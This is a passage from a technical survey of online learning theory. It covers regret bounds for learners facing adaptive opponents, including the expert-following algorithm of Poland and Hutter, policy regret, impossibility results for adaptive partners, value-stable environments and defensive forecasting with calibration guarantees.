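To express the regret in rounds instead of blocks, note that T blocks contain about T^(17/16) rounds. R rounds therefore make up about R^(16/17) blocks, and the regret is of order R^(14/17)√ln R. Poland and Hutter give the exponent as 15/17, slightly more than this conversion requires, and round it up to get a simpler bound:

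regret against expert i = O(wᵢ^(−22) + kᵢR^(9/10)),

where kᵢ is the expert's complexity. It holds in expectation and also with a probability that approaches one as the game gets longer. Regret per round falls at least as fast as R^(−1/10), so the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction for every ten-billionfold increase in the number of rounds.

Poland's argument, which removes the largest term in the one-round analysis, improves this rate to R^(−1/3+ε) for any positive ε. A tenfold reduction then takes little more than a thousand times as many rounds. As ε shrinks, the power of 1/w in the fixed term grows, and the blocks have to lengthen more slowly. If their length grows like t^β, the same calculation gives an exponent no better than −1/(3 + 3β). To get within 0.01 of −1/3, β must be at most about 0.03, so the first two-round block comes after about five billion one-round blocks. Improving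 the rate in the bound can therefore delay when the learner notices that tit-for-tat responds to its moves.

Longer blocks also weaken the protection that FoE gets from its noise. The noise hides which expert FoE will pick, but if the experts are deterministic, an opponent who knows their programs can work out during the block which one is in control. In each round of Matching Pennies, the opponent can rule out the active experts that disagree with the learner's moves so far in the block, then guess the move that most of the remaining experts would make. Each wrong guess rules out at least half of those experts. With blocks of 1,024 rounds, at most 1,024 experts are active, so the learner wins no more than ten rounds per block. Its share of wins goes to zero as the blocks get longer.

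This doesn't contradict the theorem, because any other active expert would have done just as badly if it had controlled the block. As with SEA, the remedy is to add an expert that tosses a fair coin in every round, since a class of deterministic programs doesn't contain one.

### As good as any computable strategy

Since the theorem covers infinite lists of experts, FoE can use the universal expert class, in which every program of L bits is an expert with weight 2⁻ᴸ. Poland and Hutter conclude that FoE performs asymptotically at least as well as any computable expert, in any online decision problem with bounded losses.

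The rate is again R^(−1/10), or R^(−1/3+ε) with other settings, but the fixed term is exponential in the length of the program. For a program of L bits it is of order 2^(22L), which is about 10⁶⁶ when L is 10. The bound is informative only when the number of rounds is larger than the fixed term.

Only finitely many experts are active in any block, so the limit of 2ᵗ computing steps in round t makes FoE computable. This limit excludes few strategies of practical interest. For example, a strategy that needs t³ steps in round t stays within the limit from round 10 on.

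### Experts on the history actually played

"As well as any computable expert" has a narrow meaning here. FoE's regret is calculated by adding up the loss an expert would have had in each block if it had taken control at the start of that block, with the opponent in the state left by the learner's earlier moves. Poland and Hutter distinguish this actual value from the ideal value, which the expert would have achieved by playing the whole game itself. Policy regret uses the ideal value.

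In passive problems the actual and ideal values are equal, but against tit-for-tat with one-round blocks they differ widely. If the learner has been defecting, the actual value of "always cooperate" is 0 points a round, because the learner follows it only for the round in which tit-for-tat retaliates. Its ideal value is 3. With blocks of B rounds, the actual value after a defection is 3 − 3/B, which approaches 3 as the blocks get longer. Poland and Hutter describe this as the purpose of lengthening the blocks.

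The same reasoning applies whenever the best expert can recover from the learner's earlier moves within a fixed number of rounds. Poland and Hutter state it for Markov decision processes, environments in which the current state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. If some computable strategy can always reach an optimal sequence of states within a fixed number of steps, then FoE is asymptotically optimal. This guarantee is absolute and holds even if the learner can observe only part of the state.

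For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and reaching the optimal sequence takes five rounds, the strategy falls short of the optimum by at most five points per block. In blocks of 50 rounds, that is at most 0.1 per round, and the shortfall per round goes to zero as the blocks grow. With the t^(1/16) schedule, however, blocks reach 50 rounds only after about 10²⁷ blocks. Poland and Hutter suggest that, under further assumptions, the statement could also cover strategies that come close to the optimum with high probability.

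A fixed recovery time is a strong requirement when the opponent is also a learner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, is not flexible. A player who uses it chooses the best response to the frequencies of the other player's past moves. Suppose two players each earn 2 if they choose the same of two options and 0 if they choose differently. If the learner has chosen the first option for 10,000 rounds, a partner who uses fictitious play will keep choosing it too. If the learner then switches to the second option, it earns nothing until it has chosen that option 10,000 times as well, although its average reward would eventually approach 2.

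The length of a meaningful trial thus grows in proportion to the number of rounds already played. Loftin and Oliehoek note that FoE relaxes the assumption of a fixed trial length only slightly, by letting trials grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds, which is 10 after 10,000 rounds. If the second option were better for both players, FoE might never learn this.

They therefore study a weaker condition than flexibility. A partner is "open-ended" if each expert would earn the same long-run average after any history, provided that the learner followed it forever. Fictitious play meets this condition for constant experts in games where both players receive the same reward. But the condition isn't strong enough for a guarantee. In a game where the learner earns 1 for choosing the same of N options as its partner and 0 otherwise, with N at least 3, every learning algorithm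 has some open-ended partner against which its average reward falls short of the best expert's by at least about

½ · ((N − 2)/N)².

This is 0.056 for three options and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches one half as N grows. The partner in the proof keeps increasing how long the learner would have to commit to one expert before the rewards settle, so the learner never observes any expert's long-run reward.

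## Mistakes that cannot be undone and other limits on any defence

Poland and Hutter illustrate irreversible mistakes with a game of heaven and hell. The learner has two experts, one that always prays and one that always curses. As long as the learner prays, it stays in heaven and loses nothing. After a single curse it goes to hell, where it loses 1 in every round whatever it does.

Anyone who knows these rules can avoid all losses by praying. But the learner doesn't know them, and in a mirror image of the game, praying sends the player to hell. If the learner prays in the first round with probability p, it goes to hell with probability 1 − p in the original game and p in the mirror image. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in one of the two games the learner's expected loss is at least about half a point per round forever.

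An ordinary partner can have the same effect. Loftin and Oliehoek describe a partner with whom the learner earns 2 points a round by always choosing option 1. If the learner ever chooses option 2, the partner switches permanently to a safe move that gives the learner only 1 point a round. Another partner does the same with the options reversed. A learner that doesn't know which partner it has can do no better than toss a coin to choose an option and stick with it, which earns 1.5 points a round on average.

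De Farias and Megiddo's opponent is harsher because it rewards only players that open with a secret sequence of moves, so almost every opening is wrong. Suppose the secret is a string of 20 heads and tails. There are about a million such strings, and the learner gets one attempt. Whatever its algorithm, the learner plays at least one of these strings with a probability of at most one in a million, and that string could be the secret. The universal expert class contains a program that plays it, but the learner can't identify that program until the opening is over.

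FoE's guarantee still holds in all these games because it compares the learner with its experts on the history actually played. Once the learner is in hell, the praying expert is evaluated there too and loses just as much.

### A way out that FoE does not find

Poland and Hutter also describe a hell that the learner can leave. If it is in hell in round t and prays for t rounds in a row, it returns to heaven. They state without proof that FoE almost surely ends up in hell for good because it explores too much.

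A short calculation shows why. If FoE uses one-round blocks and gives each expert weight 1/2, both experts enter in round 256. A learner in hell at that point has to pray in every round from 256 to 511. At an exploration rate of t^(−1/4), it explores about 58 times in these rounds, and each time it picks the cursing expert with probability 1/2. The chance that it never picks that expert while exploring is about e^(−29), or less than one in a trillion.

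Escaping gets harder over time because the required run of prayers grows with t. An attempt that starts in round t succeeds with probability at most about e^(−0.45t^(3/4)). From round 256 on, these probabilities add up to less than one in a hundred billion. Since the sum is finite, FoE escapes only finitely many times, with probability one. It also never stops exploring, so after any escape it eventually curses again.

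The "follow" rounds don't help either, because both experts lose 1 in every round in hell, so their records don't favour praying. Growing blocks don't solve the problem, because their length increases like t^(1/16) while the required run increases like t.

### Policy regret

FoE can have low regret in hell because regret ignores how the learner got there. Policy regret does not. Arora and colleagues write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after the moves x₁ to xₜ. If the learner's actual moves are X₁, X₂ and so on, its policy regret against constant actions is

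E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over actions y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y),

where both sums run from round 1 to round T. Ordinary regret has fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) in the second sum, so it changes only the current move and keeps the learner's history. For the learner that always defects against tit-for-tat, ordinary regret after 100 rounds is zero, but policy regret is 300 − 103 = 197 points.

No learner can keep its policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. The proof is a version of heaven and hell:

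1. Take any learner with k actions, where k is at least 2. Let y be its most likely first move, which has some probability p of at least 1/k.
2. The adversary assigns no losses in round 1. From round 2 on, every action loses 1 if the learner's first move was y, and 0 if it was anything else.
3. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1).
4. A player who repeated any action other than y would have lost nothing.

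The policy regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/k, which grows in proportion to T. The ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in every round. This adversary needs to remember only one move, but for the rest of the game.

Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary against which no single move is fatal. It targets EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses actions with probabilities based on their estimated past losses. The adversary simulates EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3's probabilities then become nearly equal, so with k actions it loses about 1/k per round. If a player had repeated one action, the simulated EXP3 would have given that action less and less probability, and the player's loss per round would have shrunk towards zero.

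One might expect a learner with low policy regret to have low ordinary regret as well. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, construct a game in which no learner can have both. The learner's reward depends on its last three moves:

| Previous two moves | Current move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The same again | 1/2 |
| Equal | Different | 1 |
| Different | Any | 0 |

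Over 100 rounds, a learner that always plays heads earns about 50 points, the most any constant action can earn. But "always tails" would have earned about 100 on the history actually played, so the learner's ordinary regret is about 50. A learner that alternates between heads and tails earns almost nothing. Its ordinary regret is close to zero because every expert earns almost nothing on the same history, but its policy regret is about 50.

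The conflict disappears if both players use algorithms that have low ordinary regret and are also stable, meaning that changing a few recent moves would hardly change their choices. Both players then have sublinear policy regret too. EXP3 is stable in this sense, but tit-for-tat isn't, because a single move by the learner completely changes tit-for-tat's next move.

### Opponents with a short memory

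The impossibility proof relies on an adversary with unlimited memory. If the adversary remembers only the last m moves, Arora and colleagues can turn any bandit algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret into one with sublinear policy regret. They divide the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ > m. The algorithm picks one action per batch, repeats it for all τ rounds, and then receives the average loss as if the batch had been a single round. FoE's blocks work in much the same way, but they get longer over time.

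Only the first m rounds of a batch can depend on what the learner did before it. After that, the adversary remembers nothing but the current action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had played this action from the start. If R(J) bounds the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Each batch counts for τ rounds, which gives the term τ·R(T/τ). The next term allows for a loss of up to m points at the start of each of the T/τ batches, and the last one covers an unfinished batch at the end.

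If R(J) grows like J^q, the main terms are of order τ^(1−q)T^q and T/τ. They balance when τ is of order T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and the policy regret is then of order T^(1/(2−q)). If the algorithm's regret grows like √T, q is 1/2, so the batch length is of order T^(1/3) and the policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

For example, suppose R(J) = √J, m = 1 and the game lasts a million rounds. With 10,000 batches of 100 rounds, the bound is 100 × 100 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The same algorithm's ordinary regret would be at most 1,000. For EXP3 with two actions, the leading term of the actual bound is about 43,000. The learner can choose τ without knowing m, but the bound applies only if m is smaller than τ.

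Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better method could avoid the increase in regret from √T to T^(2/3). Arora, Dinitz and colleagues report that Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that, under bandit feedback, no method can avoid it, apart from logarithmic factors. The 2014 lower bound holds even if the adversary fixes the actions' own losses in advance and the learner incurs a switching cost each time it changes its action. This cost depends only on the current and previous moves, so the adversary has memory 1.

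A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose that one of two actions is better by ε per round, but their losses drift up and down together so much that the learner can compare them only by switching. It then needs about 1/ε² switches to find the better action, which adds about 1/ε² to its loss. If it doesn't switch enough to find out, it may lose εT. When ε = T^(−1/3), both losses are about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the learner either loses about 10,000 points by switching or risks losing about 10,000 by staying with the worse action.

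With full feedback, the learner can compare actions without switching between them. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, this lets it keep its regret at order √T despite the switching costs. But other adversaries with a short memory can force regret of order T^(2/3) even with full feedback.

### A better rate for opponents that follow a fixed rule

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains policy regret of order √T against reactive opponents in a much richer kind of game. A partially observable Markov game has a hidden state that both players' moves can change, and each player sees only some signals about it. The players meet in episodes of H steps, and the learner chooses a policy, a complete plan for responding to what it sees, for each episode. The result depends on several assumptions:

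- The opponent's policy in an episode is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies.
- A small change in the learner's policy, as it appears to the opponent, changes the opponent's response only slightly.
- The learner's observations over a short window are informative enough to distinguish between different models of the game.
- The learner has a class of models that contains the true game and the opponent's true rule, and every model in it gives every possible course of an episode at least some minimum probability.

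The algorithm divides the episodes into epochs, each with a single policy. At the start of an epoch, it finds the models that fit all past data almost as well as the best-fitting model. Among these, it chooses the model and policy with the highest predicted reward. It plays the policy for m − 1 episodes and ignores the results, so that the opponent's memory fills up with the new policy. It then collects data up to a limit that depends on the epoch (2, 4, 8 and so on episodes), but stops early if the data refute the model. If it didn't check for this, the learner might stay with a bad policy for a constant fraction of the game.

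This is consistent with the lower bound for switching costs, which applies when the adversary can vary the losses from round to round. Here the opponent always reacts by the same rule, so what the learner learns about it early stays true. The √T rate is also the best possible, since even an opponent that never reacts can force it.

The opponent's memory can fade geometrically instead of having a sharp limit. If each past policy counts for 90% as much as the one after it and the game lasts 10,000 episodes, the learner has to discard about 100 episodes after each change of policy.

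The result is less useful in practice than the rate suggests. Finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general, even when the game is known. The regret bound also grows quickly with the number of possible observations. If each player has ten and the learner needs a three-step window, one factor under the square root is 10³ × 10³, or a million.

### Environments that forgive in time

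Ryabko and Hutter ask what an environment must be like for a learner to reach the optimal average reward, not just match a list of experts. They compare a player who has played optimally from the start with a latecomer who has made arbitrary moves and only learns in round k what the environment is. Let R*(k, n) be the optimal player's expected total reward in rounds k to k + n, and R(k, n) the total that the latecomer actually collects in these rounds. The environment is value-stable if, after every possible history, the latecomer has a policy for which

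P(R*(k, n) − R(k, n) > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε).

For every fixed ε > 0, d(k, ε)/k must go to zero as k grows, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n must be finite. The latecomer may therefore permanently lose some reward, but this loss must grow more slowly than the number of rounds already played. Against tit-for-tat, the latecomer loses at most 3 points, because one cooperative move restores cooperation.

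Recovery may take longer and longer, as in one of Ryabko and Hutter's examples. The learner faces an endless row of slot machines and can play the current machine, move on to the next one, or return to the first in a single step. A learner that starts late can catch up in about √k moves, so this environment is value-stable. If the learner could go back only one machine at a time and only the first machine paid, it would need k moves to return after passing k machines, so the environment would not be value-stable.

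For any countable class of value-stable environments, there is a single policy that reaches the optimal average reward in each of them. If the environments are deterministic, the policy lists them, adopts the first one consistent with the history, and plays optimally for it. It occasionally tests another environment in which a higher reward would be possible, playing optimally for that one for a while. The tests eventually eliminate the wrong hypotheses, and value-stability ensures that the reward lost to testing is a vanishing share of the total. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Arora and colleagues describe the algorithm as intractable.

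Poland and Hutter's hell with a way out isn't value-stable, because a learner that curses in round k must then pray for k rounds at full loss to get out. It is only "recoverable", meaning that after any history some policy can still achieve the best long-run average. For a countable class of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter prove that a learner can repeatedly come arbitrarily close to the optimal average, but not that it stays there. Suppose a learner curses in rounds 1,000 and 100,000 and otherwise prays. Just before the second curse, it has spent about 1% of its time in hell. When it gets out again, around round 200,000, that share has risen to about 50%.

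When mistakes are permanent, Ryabko and Hutter lower the target to the best average reward that is still possible after the worst history. In the original game of heaven and hell, an agent that stays in hell meets this target.

Value-stability is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Ryabko and Hutter show this with a list of environments that have two actions, a and b. In environment s, action a always earns 1. Action b earns 2 if the learner has played a at least s times and its longest run of b exceeds the number of times it has played a. Otherwise b earns 0. None of these environments is value-stable, because a learner that has played a for k rounds must play b for more than k rounds before b earns anything. Still, one learner succeeds in all of them. It plays a little more of a, then a long enough run of b, and repeats this until b earns 2, after which it plays only b.

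But if the list also includes an environment where action *a* earns 1 and action *b* never gives a reward, no learner succeeds in all of them. Each serious test of *b* takes up more than half of all the rounds so far. If *b* never gives a reward, the learner's average reward after such a test is below 1/2, while playing only *a* would have earned an average of 1. A learner that eventually stops testing *b* misses the reward of 2 in some environment further down the list.

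The class must also be countable. Predicting a fixed infinite sequence of bits is value-stable, since a learner that identifies the sequence can predict correctly from then on. But the class of all such sequences is uncountable, and for any deterministic learner, the diagonal attack produces a sequence that the learner always predicts incorrectly.

### Partners that no learner can rely on

In Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility result for open-ended partners, the learner knows the game and only has to match its partner's choice among N options. No mistake is permanent, but the partner knows the learner's algorithm and has unlimited computing power. The proof uses a different partner depending on whether the learner ever settles on one option.

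If the learner always settles on one option eventually, the partner first calculates which option the learner is least likely to settle on. It then chooses at random until the learner has very probably settled. From then on, the partner plays the calculated option whenever the learner chose it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. The learner has probably settled on a different option and earns 1/N per round on average, although repeatedly choosing the partner's option would earn 1. With ten options, the learner's expected shortfall is at least about 0.8 per round.

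If the learner never stops switching, the partner calculates how long the learner will probably stay with its current option. The partner plays at random for that long and would start to match the learner only afterwards, but by then the learner has usually switched. In a game with ten options, the learner earns about 0.1 per round, although it would have earned 1 by committing to any one option. SEA and FoE both keep exploring, so this partner defeats them.

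A learner might instead decide at random whether to settle. This reduces its loss to each partner, but whatever probabilities it uses, it still loses a fixed amount per round to one of the partners.

If the learner is computable and never settles, a computable partner can defeat it. If the learner might settle, the partner's calculation might never finish, so the general theorem has to allow uncomputable partners. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner can succeed against every computable open-ended partner. They also suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. If the partners in the proof shared the learner's reward, they would violate this assumption, because they give up most of that reward by playing at random.

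### Adversarial rewards in contextual bandits

Blanchard and colleagues showed that, in contextual bandits with finitely many actions, a rich set of contexts and adversarial rewards, no single algorithm succeeds on every stream of contexts on which some algorithm could. This result concerns ordinary regret, so it holds even when mistakes have no lasting consequences. But universal learning is still possible on many streams, including those in which each context is drawn independently from the same distribution.

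## Forecasting so that no betting strategy can profit

Defensive forecasting chooses probability forecasts that agree with the outcomes in specified ways, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Its basic version is deterministic. A forecaster who gives a 0.5 probability of rain every day also needs no randomness to limit its losses, but its forecasts are of little use, and defensive forecasting gives better ones.

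Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), describe forecasting as a game between a forecaster, an adversary who controls the outcomes, and a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. A round goes like this:

1. The sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make.
2. The forecaster announces a forecast p between 0 and 1.
3. The adversary chooses the outcome y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day.
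4. The sceptic gains S(p)(y − p).

The stake is the number of tickets the sceptic buys at price p. Each ticket pays 1 if it rains. A negative stake means the sceptic sells tickets. The adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome, which would let it win every round of Matching Pennies. In return, the forecaster sees how the sceptic would bet at every price.

The bets serve as statistical tests. If it rains with the forecast probabilities and the sceptic can't go into debt, the chance that the sceptic ever multiplies its capital by C is at most 1/C, so a large profit is evidence against the forecasts. Conversely, Jean Ville proved that for any event with a forecast probability below ε, some betting strategy multiplies its capital by more than 1/ε if the event happens.

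### Finding the safe forecast

If S is continuous, the forecaster can always find a forecast at which the sceptic can't gain:

- If S(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1. The sceptic gains S(1)(y − 1), which is zero if it rains and at most zero if it doesn't.
- Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0. The sceptic gains S(0)y, which is again at most zero.
- Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Forecast a p with S(p) = 0, and the sceptic gains nothing.

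For example, suppose the sceptic announces S(p) = 2 − 5p.

| Forecast | Stake | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

This sceptic buys when the price is below 0.4 and sells when it is above. The forecaster therefore sets the price at 0.4, where the sceptic doesn't bet, and it can do this without knowing anything about the weather. If the stake were 1 + p, which is always positive, the forecaster would set the price at 1, and the sceptic would gain nothing if it rained and lose 2 if it didn't.

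The forecaster can find the root by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth. The forecaster has no random draws to keep secret, so an adversary who knows its code gains no advantage.

### Bets that produce calibration

Forecasts that withstand a set of bets can still be poor if those bets test too little. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts with a test that compares only the average forecast with the average outcome. When forecasting rain, the resulting forecaster predicts 1 if it rained the previous day and 0 if it did not. If rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, and its first forecast is 0, it is wrong every day. Yet the total of its forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 1.

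They also consider a forecaster who must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature falls below it on 90% of days. The forecaster can meet this target without using any temperature readings, by naming the highest possible temperature on nine days out of ten and the lowest possible on the tenth.

A more useful test is calibration. In the standard example, which Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, also uses, it should rain on 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. To test this, the sceptic needs a continuous function I(p) that is 1 at p = 0.3 and falls to 0 a short distance away on either side. If its capital is K, it stakes εI(p)K, where ε is at most 1/2. It therefore bets on rain only when the forecast is close to 0.3. After n rounds, it has multiplied its capital by

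(1 + εI(p₁)(y₁ − p₁)) × … × (1 + εI(pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ)).

Suppose that this product is at most C. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t², which holds for |t| ≤ 1/2, gives

Σ I(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) / Σ I(pᵢ) ≤ ln C / (ε Σ I(pᵢ)) + ε.

The left side measures how much more often it rained than the forecaster predicted on days with a forecast near 0.3. A second sceptic, who stakes −εI(p)K, tests whether it rained less often than predicted on those days.

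To cover all forecasts, Vovk and colleagues mix many such strategies. Suppose 100 functions cover the interval from 0 to 1. Betting in two directions with each function gives 200 strategies, and each strategy receives 1/200 of the initial capital. The combined stake is still continuous, so the forecaster can stop the total from growing. No strategy can end up with more than the total, so none can multiply its share by more than 200. With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 days on which the forecast was close to 0.3, the bound is 5.3/500 + 0.05, or about 0.06. A smaller ε lowers the bound further if there are enough days.

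When ε is very small, the combined stake is approximately proportional to

S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all past rounds. The kernel K(p, pᵢ) is close to 1 when p is close to the earlier forecast pᵢ and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose it has rained more often than forecast on days with forecasts near 0.4, and less often on days with forecasts near 0.6. S is then positive at 0.4 and negative at 0.6, and the forecaster can pick a root in between. Vovk and colleagues call this algorithm K29, after a 1929 paper by Andrei Kolmogorov whose proof it adapts.

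In one simulation, K29's forecasts for 1,000 random bits were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of ones so far. The next 1,000 bits were all zeros, and K29's forecasts moved towards 0 fairly quickly. The final 1,000 were all ones, and the forecasts moved towards 1 but paused around 0.5. This is a single artificial sequence, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence about its performance on real data.

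Perdomo and Recht give a short proof of the rate. They multiply each day's error y − p by a list of features of the forecast and add up the resulting vectors. A new day changes the squared length of the total by

2S(p)(y − p) + (the squared length of the new vector).

The forecaster keeps the first term at or below zero, so if no new vector is longer than M, the total is no longer than M√T after T rounds. With a suitable kernel, this bounds the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of |Σ f(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| over all functions f with values from 0 to 1 and a slope of at most 1. The bound is √(2T), or about 141 after 10,000 rounds.

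Perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated but does not reflect the pattern. Vovk and colleagues therefore let the test functions also depend on other information, such as yesterday's weather. A sceptic who bets only after dry days would then force the forecaster to account for the alternation.

### Competing with experts

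Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, applies the method to experts that forecast probabilities. The loss is quadratic, (p − y)². Let L be the learner's total loss and Lₖ that of expert k. With K experts, the sceptic's capital becomes

W = Σ exp(2(L − Lₖ)),

where the sum runs over the experts. It starts at K, because all losses are zero at first. If the learner can prevent W from growing, no single term can exceed K. Taking logarithms gives

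L ≤ Lₖ + (ln K)/2

for every expert k.

The learner can always prevent W from growing. If it rains with probability p, a forecast of p has the lowest expected loss, and any other forecast g has an expected loss that is higher by (p − g)². Vovk shows that this difference is large enough that, for every p, if the learner forecasts p, the average of W after rain and W after a dry day, with weights p and 1 − p, is no higher than the current W. But the learner needs W not to rise after either outcome. If some forecast makes the two possible values of W equal, both equal their average, so neither is higher than the current W. If there is no such forecast, 0 or 1 works for the same reason as in the original game.

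Suppose two experts forecast the chance of rain as 0.2 and 0.8 every day. On the first day, the learner forecasts 0.5, and W falls from 2 to 1.98 whether or not it rains. If it rains, the second expert gains credit, and the learner's next forecast rises to about 0.65.

For 16 experts, the regret is at most 1.4 points however long the game lasts, whereas the bound for FPL was 333 points after 10,000 rounds. Most of this difference arises because FPL's bound covers arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, while Vovk's relies on the curvature of the quadratic loss. Vovk shows that defensive forecasting achieves the same bound as the older Aggregating Algorithm, and credits Watkins with proving that this bound is the best possible. A similar result holds for logarithmic loss, with ln K in place of (ln K)/2.

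The calculation also works for an infinite list if each expert's term in W is multiplied by the expert's prior weight. The regret is then at most half the expert's complexity in nats. For a 1,000-bit program, this bound is about 347 points, which is less than 0.1 per round after about 3,500 rounds. However, the learner would have to run every program on the list.

Vovk's experts may also be second-guessers, whose advice depends continuously on the learner's forecast. For example, because people tend to give forecasts too close to 0 or 1, a second-guesser could move such forecasts towards 0.5, replacing 0.9 with 0.82 and 0.1 with 0.18. The learner has to find a forecast that competes with the expert's correction of it. The same proof works because the inequality holds for every pair of forecasts p and g, even when g depends on p. The search for a forecast only requires this dependence to be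 continuous.

*Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, 2010) shows that the Aggregating Algorithm can, after some adaptation, handle second-guessing experts with the same guarantees. Vovk, a co-author, had doubted that it could handle them at all.

### An adversary that contradicts every forecast

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster expects to be calibrated. He doubted that any forecaster could be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, but did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that none can be. If it rains with probability f(p) whenever the forecast is p, and f(p) never equals p, then the frequency of rain on days with forecast p approaches f(p) instead of p.

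Dawid's version is simpler and uses the diagonal attack again, with a threshold at 0.5. It rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 0.5, so no deterministic forecaster is calibrated.

A sceptic can profit from this rule by staking 1 when p < 0.5 and −1 otherwise. It gains 0.6 at a forecast of 0.4 if the outcome is 1, and 0.5 at a forecast of 0.5 if the outcome is 0. The sceptic can profit at every forecast because its stake jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero. A second-guessing expert with the same threshold would have no loss, while the learner's quadratic loss would be at least 0.25 a day.

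The continuity condition excludes this sceptic and this expert, but not the adversary. If the sceptic's stake falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.499 to −1 at 0.501, it is zero at 0.5, so the sceptic gains nothing there even though the adversary still contradicts the forecast. Vovk and colleagues explain that when K29-like forecasters play against Dawid's rule, their forecasts get ever closer to 0.5, some just below it and some just above. Anyone who reads the forecasts with limited precision sees a long series of 50% forecasts and rain on about half of the days. Only an observer who can distinguish 0.4999 from 0.5 can detect that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

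### A little randomness

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that a forecaster who randomises can also pass tests with sharp thresholds. The adversary may know the probability of each possible forecast, but it must choose the outcome before seeing which one is drawn.

Suppose the forecaster picks 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability. The sceptic with the threshold at 0.5 buys a ticket at 0.499 and sells one at 0.501. Its expected gain is (0.501 − 0.499)/2 = 0.001, whether or not it rains. The forecaster can make this gain arbitrarily small by moving the two forecasts closer together.

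*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) proves this in general by smoothing the sceptic's stakes until they are continuous and then applying the deterministic method. When there are two outcomes, the forecaster has to choose randomly between at most two forecasts, which can be arbitrarily close together. Vovk also lets the forecaster bet against the random number generator to check that its numbers are sound. The forecaster then wins from the generator whatever the sceptic wins from the forecaster, to within an arbitrarily small margin.

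A simple way to randomise is to run the deterministic algorithm and randomly round its forecasts to a grid. With steps of 0.05, as in Perdomo and Recht's example, a forecast of 0.89 should become 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.89. (Their text swaps the two probabilities.) With a grid of about T^(1/3) steps, the calibration error at each grid point over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds. Most calibration algorithms have this rate, but Dagan and colleagues improved on it in 2025.

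The same limit appears when a learner turns forecasts into decisions. Perdomo and Recht's learner acts every round as if the forecast were the true probability. Their defensive forecaster keeps the learner's total loss close to its expected value under the forecasts, and does the same for every constant action. The learner always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast, so its total loss can't be much higher than that of any constant action. If the outcome changes an action's loss by at most B, the regret over T rounds is at most 2B√(2T), or about 283 for B = 1 and 10,000 rounds.

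This argument is deterministic, but it requires the effect of the outcome on the learner's loss to vary continuously with the forecast, which it doesn't in Matching Pennies. If p is the forecast probability that the opponent guesses heads, the learner should show tails when p is above 0.5 and heads when it is below. An opponent who knows the algorithm can follow Dawid's rule and guess heads exactly when p is below 0.5. If the forecaster instead chooses between 0.499 and 0.501 with equal probability, this small difference in the forecast is enough to make the learner show heads or tails with equal probability.

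### Newer versions of the method

The search for a root works because the forecast is a single number. When the forecast has several numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, wind and rainfall, the forecaster has to solve an expected variational inequality. This means finding a probability distribution over forecasts p such that the expected value of S(p)·(y − p) is at most a small tolerance for every possible outcome y. *Defensive Generation* (2026) uses recent fast algorithms for this problem to extend defensive forecasting to high-dimensional outcomes.

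Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, let an ordinary no-regret algorithm play the sceptic:

1. In each round, the no-regret algorithm picks a test function h from a given class.
2. The forecaster solves the variational inequality for h, so that this test can't gain on average, whatever the outcome.
3. The total gain of the tests that the algorithm picked is therefore at most about zero.
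4. No fixed test in the class can do better than the algorithm's picks by more than the algorithm's regret.

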